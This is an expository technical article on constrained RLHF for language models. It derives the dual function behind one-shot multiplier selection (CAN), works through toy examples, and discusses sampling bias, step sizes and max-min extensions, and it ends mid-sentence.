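# One-shot alignment of language models under constraints, and its extension by iterative dualisation

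## What constrained alignment asks of a language model

Constrained alignment trains a language model to maximise one measure of quality, usually helpfulness, while meeting a minimum on others, usually concerning safety. It is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training steers the model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Ordinary RLHF uses a single score, while constrained alignment uses a separate score for each measure.

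A person or a procedure then has to decide how much weight each requirement gets. The first methods adjusted the weights while the model was training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, computed the weights beforehand and trained the model once. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, replaced that single pass with repeated ones.

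### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model responds to a prompt x by sampling the words of a response y, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. For the mathematics, it is enough to treat the model as a probability distribution over whole responses to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it π(y | x). Alignment starts from a policy that can already follow instructions, usually after supervised training on examples of good answers. A frozen copy of this starting policy, the reference model π_ref, is the point of comparison for everything that follows.

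Nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers learn one from comparisons. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links their choices to a hidden score r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead raises that chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The reward model is the network that outputs the score r, and it is often a copy of the language model changed to output a single number. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

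The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, and its position may differ from prompt to prompt. This hardly matters for a reward, but it does matter for a safety requirement.

### The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation

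A reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against it exploits its errors. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied this problem in dialogue using GPT-2, a small and now old language model. When they trained it to maximise only one automatic score, that score kept rising, but a separate evaluation of text quality improved at first and then declined.

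The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its starting point. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The training objective becomes:

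maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

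This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. A one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. The formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers have traditionally approximated the solution with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses from the model and scores them throughout training.

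Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a recorded choice, written in terms of the policy itself. Training then minimises

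−ln σ( β ln[π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β ln[π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)] )

averaged over a fixed dataset, with y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the other. This is ordinary supervised training. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during the run. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO. It solves a problem with one reward and no constraints, though, and it becomes useful for constrained alignment only once somebody has folded the constraints into that one reward.

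### Adding a requirement

Helpfulness and safety can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer: a full, well-organised answer is the more helpful one and a refusal is the safer one. When they asked annotators for a single overall preference, agreement between annotators was 61.65%. When they asked about the two qualities separately, it was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Separate questions yield separate datasets, and from these developers can train a reward r for helpfulness and a safety score g. (Dai and colleagues work with a "cost" that is higher for more harmful responses. The safety score g is that cost with its sign flipped.)

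The constrained problem, in the form that Huang and colleagues use, is:

maximise over π: E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to: E_π[g_j(x, y)] − E_π_ref[g_j(x, y)] ≥ b_j, for j = 1, …, m

The language model should be as helpful as possible while staying near the reference model and beating the reference model's average on each of m safety scores by at least the margin b_j. The safety requirement applies to an average over prompts and responses, not to each response.

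Earlier methods required the average safety score to exceed a fixed threshold. For any given score the two forms are equivalent, since subtracting the reference model's average from the threshold gives the margin. The margin is easier to use because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero. Suppose the reference model averages −2 and the threshold is 1, so that training must raise the average by 3. A second safety model that adds 2 points to every response would fit the annotators' choices equally well, but the reference model would then average 0 and the same threshold would require a rise of only 1. A margin of 3 would still require a rise of 3, because any shift that depends only on the prompt changes both averages equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

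Dai and colleagues also had annotators label each response as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to score unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. This gives a threshold at zero a definite meaning. A margin, however, measures improvement relative to the reference model, and a very unsafe model may still be unsafe after a large improvement. A developer who sets b therefore needs to know how safe the reference model is.

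### The multiplier as a price

The usual route to a constrained problem is to turn each requirement into a term of the objective. Write h_j(x, y) = g_j(x, y) − E_π_ref[g_j] − b_j. The average of h_j is the slack in constraint j: positive when the policy exceeds the requirement and negative when it falls short. The Lagrangian adds each slack to the objective with a weight λ_j ≥ 0, called the multiplier or dual variable:

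L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ₁ E_π[h₁] + … + λ_m E_π[h_m]

The multiplier λ sets the weight of safety relative to reward. At λ = 2, one point of average safety counts as much as two points of average reward. Once λ is fixed, maximising L is an ordinary alignment problem with the combined reward r + λg, because the remaining parts of h are constants that don't affect which policy is best. PPO or DPO can handle that problem, so the hard part is finding λ.

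The best policy for the combined reward violates the requirement if the weight λ on it is too low, and gives up helpfulness unnecessarily if λ is too high. At the right λ, the policy meets the requirement exactly, unless it would have met it anyway, in which case the right λ is zero. The right λ is the value λ ≥ 0 that minimises the maximum of L over policies. If at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and the policy can be any distribution, then the policy that maximises L at the right λ also solves the constrained problem.

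Guessing a weight does little to ensure that the constraint is met, as a toy example shows. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a refusal (r = 0, g = 1) and a full answer (r = 2, g = 0), and the reference model gives each half the time. The required margin is 0.2, so the trained model must refuse at least 70% of the time. With β = 1 and a weight of λ on g, the exact solution refuses with probability σ(λ − 2).

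| Weight λ on safety | Refusals after training | Change in average safety | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | −0.38 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 27% | −0.23 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.85 | 70% | +0.20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 95% | +0.45 | 0.09 |

Equal weights on helpfulness and safety here produce a model less safe than the one training started from. The right weight also changes with the setting. With λ fixed at 2.85, doubling β lowers the safety gain to 0.10, half the required margin, while halving β raises it to 0.35. On a real dataset, the right weight also depends on the scales of two learned scores and on how often they conflict, which nobody can know in advance. Zhang and colleagues likewise object that hand-picked weights are specific to a dataset, take time to tune, and do not guarantee that the model meets its constraints.

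Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of their method, which adjusts the weight during training. This result doesn't rule out fixed weights, because in theory some fixed weight is the right one, and a grid of seven with nothing between 2 and 5 can easily miss it.

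### Changing the price during training

Safe RLHF was, by its authors' account, the first method to bring constrained reinforcement learning into RLHF. It alternates two small steps. The first nudges the model, by PPO, towards higher reward minus λ times cost. The second nudges λ according to the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · J

where α is a step size and J is the amount by which the average cost of recent responses exceeds its limit. The multiplier rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough. The logarithm keeps it positive.

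Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds this way. Annotators judged 53.08% of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before training and 2.45% after the third round. The changing multiplier accounts for only part of that drop, because each round also used newly annotated data and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF lacks formal guarantees on how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

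Moskovitz and colleagues used the same method for a different purpose. They wanted each component of a composite reward to rise to the point where it stops tracking quality, and no further. In their two most successful variants, the objective was to stay close to the original model, and the constraints required each component score to reach that point. Both variants beat ordinary PPO on their evaluation. A third, which maximised the combined reward while capping each component, did worse, which they attributed to unstable optimisation. Even for the successful variants, Moskovitz and colleagues had to squash the multipliers into a bounded range and reduce the momentum of their updates, because the multipliers otherwise stayed high for too long after the model had met its constraints.

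That lag is the root of the trouble. While the model is unsafe, the multiplier climbs. By the time the model meets the requirement the multiplier is too high, and it comes down only after the model has overshot. Then it falls too far, and the cycle starts again. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the cycle with a problem simple enough to solve by hand. In its smallest version, one number u moves to increase the product uv while another number v moves to decrease it, and the only resting point is u = v = 0. With step size α, simultaneous updates give

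u_new = u + αv, v_new = v − αu

and each round multiplies the squared distance from the resting point by 1 + α². The pair circles outward for ever. At α = 0.1 it is about 64% farther away after 100 rounds.

The example has no KL penalty, which would damp the circling. If we subtract βu²/2 from the product as a crude substitute for the penalty, then for β below 2 the pair spirals inward whenever α is smaller than β. So the example shows only that simultaneous updates may fail to settle, depending on the step sizes. A real network's objective is not concave in the weights, so this calculation can't be used to choose a safe step size for it. The general theorems for these methods cover the average of all the models produced during training, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer normally deploys the last one.

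The procedure also needs a lot of compute and memory. Every change in λ changes the objective during training, so the model has to keep generating new responses for scoring. In Safe RLHF, the reward model and the cost model are each as large as the model being trained, and the frozen reference model has to be available too. Training the model to completion at each value of λ would make the multiplier updates less noisy, but each update would then require a full training run.

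### What "one-shot" means

Huang and colleagues use "one-shot" for a method that trains the language model once, with a fixed objective, as standard RLHF does. The term is unrelated to one-shot prompting, where a user puts a single worked example into the prompt, and it doesn't mean that training takes one step or learns from one response. The method still needs a source of reward and safety scores, and it needs many sampled responses from the reference model before training begins. A developer who changes the margin needs a new multiplier and a new training run.

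A one-shot method keeps the multiplier fixed during training, like a guessed weight, but calculates its value beforehand. The highest value of the Lagrangian at each λ has an explicit formula that involves only the reference model's responses, so the right multiplier can be found before the language model is trained. Moskovitz and colleagues warn that training with the optimal multipliers held fixed need not reach the constrained solution. Their warning concerns constrained reinforcement learning in general, where several policies can tie for the best at a given multiplier and some of them can break the constraint. The KL penalty removes the ties, because exactly one policy among all possible distributions is best at each λ. However, a network with a finite number of weights may not be able to represent that policy, or training may not find it. Zhang and colleagues address this gap by revisiting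 the multiplier after the model has trained.

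## How one optimisation replaces the constrained problem

The exact solution of the ordinary alignment problem gives a formula for computing the right multiplier before training. The derivation below uses one constraint, with notes on where several constraints behave differently.

### The best policy at a fixed multiplier

Take a single prompt and fix λ. Let s(y) = r(y) + λh(y) be the combined score of response y, where h(y) is the safety score g(y) minus its reference average minus the margin b. The Lagrangian is then E_π[s] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is the ordinary alignment objective with s in place of the reward. Its solution has the familiar form:

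π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s(y) / β) / Z_λ, where Z_λ = E_ref[exp(s / β)]

Here E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses to the prompt. A short calculation confirms that no other policy does better. Rearranging the formula gives s(y) = β ln(π_λ(y) / π_ref(y)) + β ln Z_λ. If we substitute this into the Lagrangian of an arbitrary policy π, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

E_π[s] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z_λ − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

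Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So π_λ alone maximises the Lagrangian, and the maximum is β ln Z_λ. Huang and colleagues reach the same result through a variational formula that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983.

### The dual function and its slope

A policy can have a separate distribution for each prompt, so the calculation applies to every prompt on its own. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

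D(λ) = β E_x ln E_ref exp((r + λh) / β)

The trained model appears nowhere in this expression. It needs only the reference model's responses and their two scores. Since h differs from g by a constant, the constant can come out of the logarithm:

D(λ) = β E_x ln E_ref exp((r + λg) / β) − λ(E_π_ref[g] + b)

The margin now appears only in the last term, which is linear in λ. Changing the margin changes the curve's slope but not its curvature, and the same scored responses can be used for every margin.

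Differentiating D with respect to λ gives, for each prompt, a ratio: E_ref[h · exp((r + λh) / β)] divided by E_ref[exp((r + λh) / β)]. This is a weighted average of h, and the weights are exactly those that turn π_ref into π_λ. Therefore

dD/dλ = E_π_λ[h]

The slope of the dual function D at λ equals the constraint's slack under π_λ, the policy that perfect training at that λ would produce. Where the slope is negative, π_λ is not safe enough.

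For the second derivative, consider a small increase dλ in the multiplier. It multiplies the probability of response y by about 1 + (g(y) − ḡ) · dλ / β, where ḡ is the average safety score under π_λ for that prompt. Responses safer than ḡ gain probability and the others lose it. The average safety score then rises at the rate

d²D/dλ² = E_x Var_π_λ[g] / β

The variance is measured among responses to the same prompt and excludes differences between prompts, because training changes only the responses. With several constraints, the gradient is the vector of slacks, and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is the covariance matrix of the safety scores, averaged over prompts and divided by β.

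A variance cannot be negative, so D is convex: it has no local minimum apart from the global one. With one constraint, it also follows that average safety never falls as λ rises. There is a quicker argument for convexity. For any fixed policy the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ, and D is the highest of all these lines at each point. (The appendix by Huang and colleagues calls D a pointwise minimum of such lines, which would make it concave. They evidently mean the maximum.)

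### Why the minimum solves the original problem

Let λ⋆ be the value of λ ≥ 0 that minimises D. If the slope of D at zero is non-negative, then λ⋆ = 0 and the policy π_0 already meets the requirement. Otherwise λ⋆ is positive, the slope at λ⋆ is zero, and the corresponding policy meets the requirement exactly. In both cases, λ⋆ times the slack is zero.

Let J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) be the original objective, and let π be any policy that meets the requirement. Its slack is non-negative, so J(π) is at most L(π, λ⋆), which is at most D(λ⋆) because D is the maximum of L over policies. The multiplier term vanishes at π_λ⋆, so D(λ⋆) equals J(π_λ⋆). Therefore no policy that meets the requirement has a higher objective than π_λ⋆, which also meets it.

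The lowest value of D equals the highest value of J among compliant policies, a property called strong duality. At other values of λ, D(λ) is still an upper bound on J for every compliant policy.

This argument assumes that λ⋆ exists, which is where strict feasibility comes in. At least one policy must exceed the requirement by some amount ρ > 0. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, work with the same dual function in a problem where training maximises one population's reward and keeps another's above a floor. They turn strict feasibility into a bound on the multiplier. If a policy π̃ has slack ρ, then

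λ⋆ ≤ (D(0) − J(π̃)) / ρ

The proof is D(0) ≥ D(λ⋆) ≥ L(π̃, λ⋆) ≥ J(π̃) + λ⋆ρ, where the last step is an equality if ρ is the exact slack. A developer can therefore work out in advance how far to search. With several constraints, a single policy has to exceed all of them at once. For example, a minimum on refusals and a minimum on full answers may be impossible to meet together even if each is easy to meet separately.

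The right multiplier is unique if, for at least some prompts, different responses have different safety scores. For several constraints, Huang and colleagues require that no weighted combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone. If a developer entered the same safety score twice with the same margin, only the sum of the two multipliers would matter, so infinitely many pairs would give the same policy.

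### An example with three responses

Suppose there is one prompt, β = 1, and three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward r | Safety score g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| B, a cautious partial answer | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| C, a refusal | 0.2 | 0 | 2 |

The reference model's average safety score is 0.2. With a margin of 0.8, the trained model's average must reach 1.0, so h = g − 1. Training on reward alone gives A a probability of 0.78 and lowers the average safety score to −0.53. The slack is then −1.53, so λ has to rise.

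The slack is zero when the unnormalised probabilities, each multiplied by its own h, add up to zero. B has h = 0 and drops out, which leaves

−2 · 0.5 · e^(2 − λ) + 1 · 0.2 · e^(2λ) = 0

This gives e^(3λ) = 5e², and so λ⋆ = (2 + ln 5) / 3, or about 1.20.

| λ | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Average g | Slack | Average r | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.53 | −1.53 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
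| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.81 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 1.57 | +0.57 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The dual function reaches its minimum, ln 6.044 − 1.203 = 0.596, in the row where the slack is zero. The policy in that row has an average reward of 0.816 and a KL divergence from the reference model of 0.2206, so the original objective is also 0.596. The constraint lowers the objective by 0.95, from the 1.55 available without it.

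A policy that always refuses has a slack of 1 and an objective of −ln 5, or −1.61. Latham and Moharrami's bound is therefore (1.55 + 1.61) / 1 = 3.16, which is valid but well above the true value of 1.20.

The value λ⋆ is the rate at which the best achievable objective falls as the margin b increases, because b enters D only through the term −λb. In the example, raising the margin from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the best achievable objective by about 0.012.

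### Margins already met and margins out of reach

Training on reward alone lowers the average safety score by 0.73 relative to the reference model. A constraint with a margin of −0.73 or below is therefore met at λ = 0 and has no effect. A margin of zero, which requires the model to be at least as safe on average as the reference model, needs a multiplier of λ = 0.61.

The multiplier rises steeply as the margin approaches 1.8, the largest that any policy can achieve. It is 2.39 for a margin of 1.5, 3.61 for 1.7 and 6.00 for 1.79. At 1.8 the requirement is feasible but not strictly feasible, and no finite multiplier is large enough. Only a policy that always refuses reaches that margin, whereas the exponential formula for π_λ gives every response some probability. As λ grows, π_λ approaches the always-refusing policy, and D falls towards −1.61 but never reaches it.

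If the margin is above 1.8, no policy can comply, and D(λ) falls without limit as λ grows. For a margin of 2, it eventually drops by 0.2 for every unit added to λ. In practice, a multiplier that keeps growing while the slack stays negative suggests that no policy can comply, and the upper-bound property can prove it. No policy in this example has an objective below −1.61, so if D(λ) falls below −1.61 for some λ, no compliant policy exists.

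### The two-stage scheme

Huang and colleagues call their procedure CAN (Constrained Alignment via dualizatioN). The developer first minimises D over λ ≥ 0 to obtain λ⋆, then trains the language model once on the combined reward r + λ⋆g, with the same β. The first stage has one unknown per constraint, regardless of the model's size.

Huang and colleagues contrast this with constrained DPO, an earlier method that trains a model at each trial value of λ, measures its slack and uses that to adjust λ. The measured slack estimates dD/dλ, which the formula above gives without training. They also point out that the earlier method does not prevent λ from going negative.

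Omitting the restriction λ ≥ 0 can make the model less safe. Suppose the margin in the three-response example were −1, so that the developer would tolerate a loss of one point. Training on reward alone loses only 0.73, so the right multiplier is zero. Without the restriction, the minimum of D lies at about −0.45. Training at that value would reward unsafe answers until the model had lost the full point, because the minimisation would enforce the constraint as an equality rather than a lower bound.

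The exact equivalence also depends on knowing the averages in D, which a developer has to estimate from samples. It further depends on closing the gap between π_λ⋆ and a real network, a problem that Zhang and colleagues address.

Latham and Moharrami ran an experiment without the network. They took about 74,000 training examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts with two responses each, and treated the two responses as the only options, so the formula gives the policy directly. They maximised safety subject to a constraint on helpfulness. They set the helpfulness threshold 70% of the way from the reference average to the highest average the available responses allowed.

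On the training data, the average helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, just short of the threshold of −0.647. On about 7,000 test examples it was −0.629, which meets the threshold. The safety score also rose, from −1.90 to −1.60. The same learned scores were used to set the target and evaluate the result, so the experiment supports the optimisation but doesn't show what people would think of the answers.

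### How large a step is safe

Huang and colleagues minimise D by projected gradient descent. Each step subtracts a fixed multiple of the slope, called the step size, from λ and resets λ to zero if it becomes negative. If the step size is too large for the curvature of D, the steps overshoot. They prove that the curvature is at most G/β, where G is the largest absolute value of g (or the largest length of the vector of safety scores), and their proof of convergence uses a step size of β/G.

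This limit is wrong in general. The curvature is a variance divided by β, and a variance is in squared points, so a bound in terms of G has to be G²/β. The published constant is safe only when G is at most 1. Latham and Moharrami obtain the G²/β bound, and also a tighter one that replaces G² with a quarter of the squared range of scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts.

The three-response example shows this failure when every safety score and the margin are multiplied by ten. The problem is the same in different units, and λ⋆ is a tenth of its former value, about 0.12. Now G = 20, so the published step size is 0.05. The curvature at the minimum is 110, well above the supposed limit of 20. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves to 0.76, then to 0.26, then back to zero, and repeats this cycle for ever. It converges with a step size of β/G² = 0.0025.

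The main result still holds after the correction. D remains smooth and convex, and gradient descent still finds the minimum, although the number of steps needed to guarantee this grows by a factor of G.

The slip doesn't seem to have mattered in the experiments either. Huang and colleagues show safety scores from about −20 to 20, which with β = 0.1 gives a corrected curvature limit of about 4,000. In their calculations, however, raising λ from 0.35 to 0.50 increases the predicted safety gain from 0.09 to 1.20, which implies an average curvature of only about 7. A developer who followed the corrected limit here would therefore take needlessly small steps. Latham and Moharrami had the same problem and used larger steps chosen by a rule of thumb, which their theorem does not cover.

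With one constraint, bisection can find the multiplier λ⋆ without a step size, because the slope of D never decreases. Each step evaluates the slope at the midpoint of an interval known to contain λ⋆ and keeps the half where the slope changes sign. Starting from the interval between 0 and 3.16 in the original example, ten halvings locate λ⋆ to within about 0.003. Latham and Moharrami use bisection for one of their algorithms. Bisection does not extend directly to several constraints, because each slack then depends on all the multipliers.

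### Other penalties for leaving the reference model

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each one applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio t = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) and averages the result over the reference model's responses. Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the KL divergence. Huang and colleagues show that the two-stage scheme extends to this family, with the dual function

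D(λ) = β E_x min_a E_ref[f⋆((r + λh) / β − a) + a]

where f⋆(u) is the largest value of ut − f(t) over t ≥ 0. The extra number a, one for each prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one. For the KL divergence, f⋆(u) = e^(u − 1), and solving for a by hand recovers the logarithmic formula. For most other choices a computer has to find a for each prompt.

The multiplier depends on the penalty. Under Pearson's divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)², the three-response example with its original scores and margin has λ⋆ = 1.64 instead of 1.20, but the probabilities are still 0.18, 0.45 and 0.37 to two decimals. A multiplier computed for one penalty may therefore be wrong for another, even when both give almost the same policy.

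The optimal multiplier may also not be unique. Latham and Moharrami note that some divergences give certain responses a probability of exactly zero, and that the dual function can then be linear over an interval. In the example, under Pearson's divergence, the probability of response A reaches zero at λ = 2.25 and that of response B at λ = 11. Every larger multiplier gives the same policy, which always refuses. The margin of 1.8, which had no finite multiplier under the KL penalty, therefore has infinitely many under Pearson's divergence.

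### Max-min rewards

A related problem has several rewards and no thresholds. In max-min RLHF, each reward stands for the preferences of a different group, and training maximises the lowest of the average rewards, minus the KL penalty. The lowest of several averages equals the lowest weighted average over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. The weights can therefore play the part of the multipliers. After exchanging the order of the maximum and the minimum, the developer finds the weights w that minimise

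β E_x ln E_ref exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k) / β)

and then trains the model once on the weighted reward. Huang and colleagues propose this extension but add that the solution always puts the whole weight on a single reward, so that comparing the rewards one at a time would be enough.

A symmetric example refutes the remark. Suppose one prompt has two responses that the reference model gives equally often, and β = 1. The first reward is 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, and the second reward is the reverse. The function above is 0.50 at equal weights and 0.62 with all the weight on either reward, so the minimum is not at a single reward.

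Following the remark here would give a lower max-min objective than leaving the model untrained. Training on the first reward alone gives the first response a probability of 73% and leaves the second group with an average reward of 0.27. After subtracting the KL penalty, the max-min objective is 0.16. The untrained reference model scores 0.50, the best possible value.

The mistake probably comes from the order of the two optimisations. For a fixed policy, the weighted average is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on one reward can always attain the minimum. When the policy is optimised for each choice of weights, the resulting function is convex, and its minimum can lie anywhere in its domain. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same convexity for sequential decision problems in general.

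In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) apply the max-min calculation while a model generates text, to choose among candidate continuations, and leave the model's parameters unchanged. In their optimal solution, all objectives with positive weight have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have an expected value at least as high.

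Under their condition, a developer can train on one group's reward alone if that reward is still the lowest, or tied for the lowest, afterwards. This happens when one group starts far behind the others, or when the KL penalty is so strong that the model hardly changes and the worst-off group remains the worst off.

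## Estimating the multiplier from sampled responses

The dual function averages over all the responses the reference model could give, which are too many to list. Huang and colleagues instead generate a sample of responses from the reference model, score them once, and compute the multiplier λ from the stored scores.

### The procedure

The developer picks K prompts, samples I responses to each from the reference model, and stores the reward r and safety score g of each response. The average of all the safety scores, ḡ, estimates the reference model's average safety.

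Gradient descent needs the slope of the dual function, which is the slack of the ideal policy π_λ. Before training, nobody can sample from π_λ, but it is only a reweighted version of the reference model, so the developer can reweight the responses already in hand. Response i to prompt k gets the weight

w_ki = exp((r_ki + λg_ki) / β) / Σ_j exp((r_kj + λg_kj) / β)

This operation is called a softmax, and it makes the weights for each prompt add up to one. The estimated slack is

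slack(λ) = (1/K) Σ_k Σ_i w_ki g_ki − ḡ − b

Projected gradient descent then runs as follows:

```
for each prompt k:
    sample I responses from the reference model
    store r_ki and g_ki for each response
g_bar = average of all g_ki
λ = 1
repeat until λ stops changing:
    for each prompt k:
        w_ki = softmax over i of (r_ki + λ g_ki) / β
        m_k  = sum over i of w_ki g_ki
    slack = average of m_k − g_bar − b
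    λ = max(0, λ − step size × slack)
```

The softmax has to run separately over each prompt's responses. Pooling all the responses would move weight from prompts with low scores to prompts with high ones, and training cannot change which prompts users send. It also helps to compute ḡ from the same prompts, as Huang and colleagues do, because a shift that affects all of a prompt's safety scores by the same amount then cancels. In 32-bit arithmetic with β = 0.1, the exponential overflows once a combined score passes about 9 points, so the code should first subtract each prompt's highest combined score, which leaves the weights unchanged.

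The last line resets a negative λ to zero, so that training never rewards unsafe answers. With several constraints, the reset belongs inside the loop, because resetting only the final result would leave the other multipliers at values computed using the negative one.

### Why too few responses give the wrong multiplier

With one response per prompt, the softmax gives that response a weight of one at every λ. The estimated safety gain is then always zero, so λ grows without bound for any positive margin. Larger samples have a milder form of the same problem, because reweighting can only favour responses in the sample.

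In the three-response example used for the derivation, with β = 1 and a margin of 0.8, the correct multiplier is 1.20. If a developer has very many prompts like this but samples two responses to each, the average safety score reaches only 0.86 even when all the weight goes to the safer response. This is short of the required 1.0, so λ grows without limit. With four responses per prompt, the estimate settles at about 1.44. Perfect training at that value would raise safety by 1.03 instead of 0.80 and lower the average reward from 0.82 to 0.66. With 16 responses the estimate is about 1.24, and with 128 it is within 0.01 of the correct value.

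For a reasonably large sample, the bias in a prompt's estimated average safety is approximately

−Cov(ρ, g) / I, where ρ = π_λ / π_ref

with the covariance taken over the responses of π_λ. If the responses that gain most probability are the safer ones, the sample understates safety and λ comes out too high. This is the usual case when the margin is large. If the riskier responses gain most, the error is in the dangerous direction. In the example, training on reward alone lowers average safety by 0.73, but with two responses per prompt the estimated loss is only 0.39. A developer willing to lose 0.5 would conclude that no safety weight was necessary, and the trained model would break the constraint.

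Adding prompts reduces the error from chance differences between them, which shrinks as 1/√K. On average it does not change this bias, which comes from having few responses per prompt.

### How many samples the experiments used

Huang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K with 128 responses each, then varied one number at a time. For reasonably large margins, λ was stable from about 600 prompts. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, λ came out too high, especially for large margins. They advise developers to worry more about the number of responses than the number of prompts, which agrees with the calculation above. The prompt axis on their poster is labelled only from 600 to 1,000, so the plot suggests that prompts beyond 600 add little, but it is weaker evidence that 600 are necessary.

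A one-shot method cannot later correct an overestimated λ, whereas the iterative method of Zhang and colleagues updates λ again after training the model.

Huang and colleagues generated text with top-p sampling at 0.9, which at each step drops the least likely words, roughly the last tenth of the probability. The sample therefore comes from a truncated version of the reference model, while the KL penalty in training is defined against the full model. Some of the missing rare responses might have had large weights.

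### Effective sample size

If a few responses hold most of the weight, a sample of 128 is only as informative as a much smaller, equally weighted sample. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, 1 / Σ_i w_ki², which equals the number of responses I when all the weights are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. For large samples, it is close to I divided by the reference average of ρ². In the three-response example at λ = 1.20, a sample of 128 has an effective size of about 91.

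The value of β matters a great deal here. Take three sampled responses with combined scores r + λg of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0:

| β | Weight of first | Weight of second | Weight of third | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | about 0% | 1.0 |

Huang and colleagues used β = 0.1. Suppose the combined scores for a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring of 128 responses then leads the second by about one point on average, and a lead of one point gives it more than 20,000 times the second's weight. The effective sample size is about 1.1. Even with a standard deviation of one point, it is only about 1.4. In both cases, the estimate is roughly the safety score of the single highest-scoring response.

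The policy π_λ itself would move much further from the reference model. If scores followed a bell curve with standard deviation τ, its KL divergence from the reference model would be τ² / (2β²), which is 50 for τ = 1 and β = 0.1. A response typical of π_λ would then turn up about once in e^50 ≈ 5 × 10²¹ samples from the reference model. Real scores do not follow a bell curve that far into the tail, so the figure is not literal, but 128 responses clearly cannot represent such a policy.

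### Did the published estimates have this problem?

The answer depends on whether Huang and colleagues rescaled their scores. Dividing both scores by ten has the same effect on the weights as raising β from 0.1 to 1. They do not mention rescaling in their algorithm or in their appendix on the estimator, and some published details suggest that they rescaled while others suggest that they did not.

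One clue is the safety gain that Huang and colleagues predicted at each λ. If scores follow a bell curve and the estimator always picks the best of n responses, the gain should be

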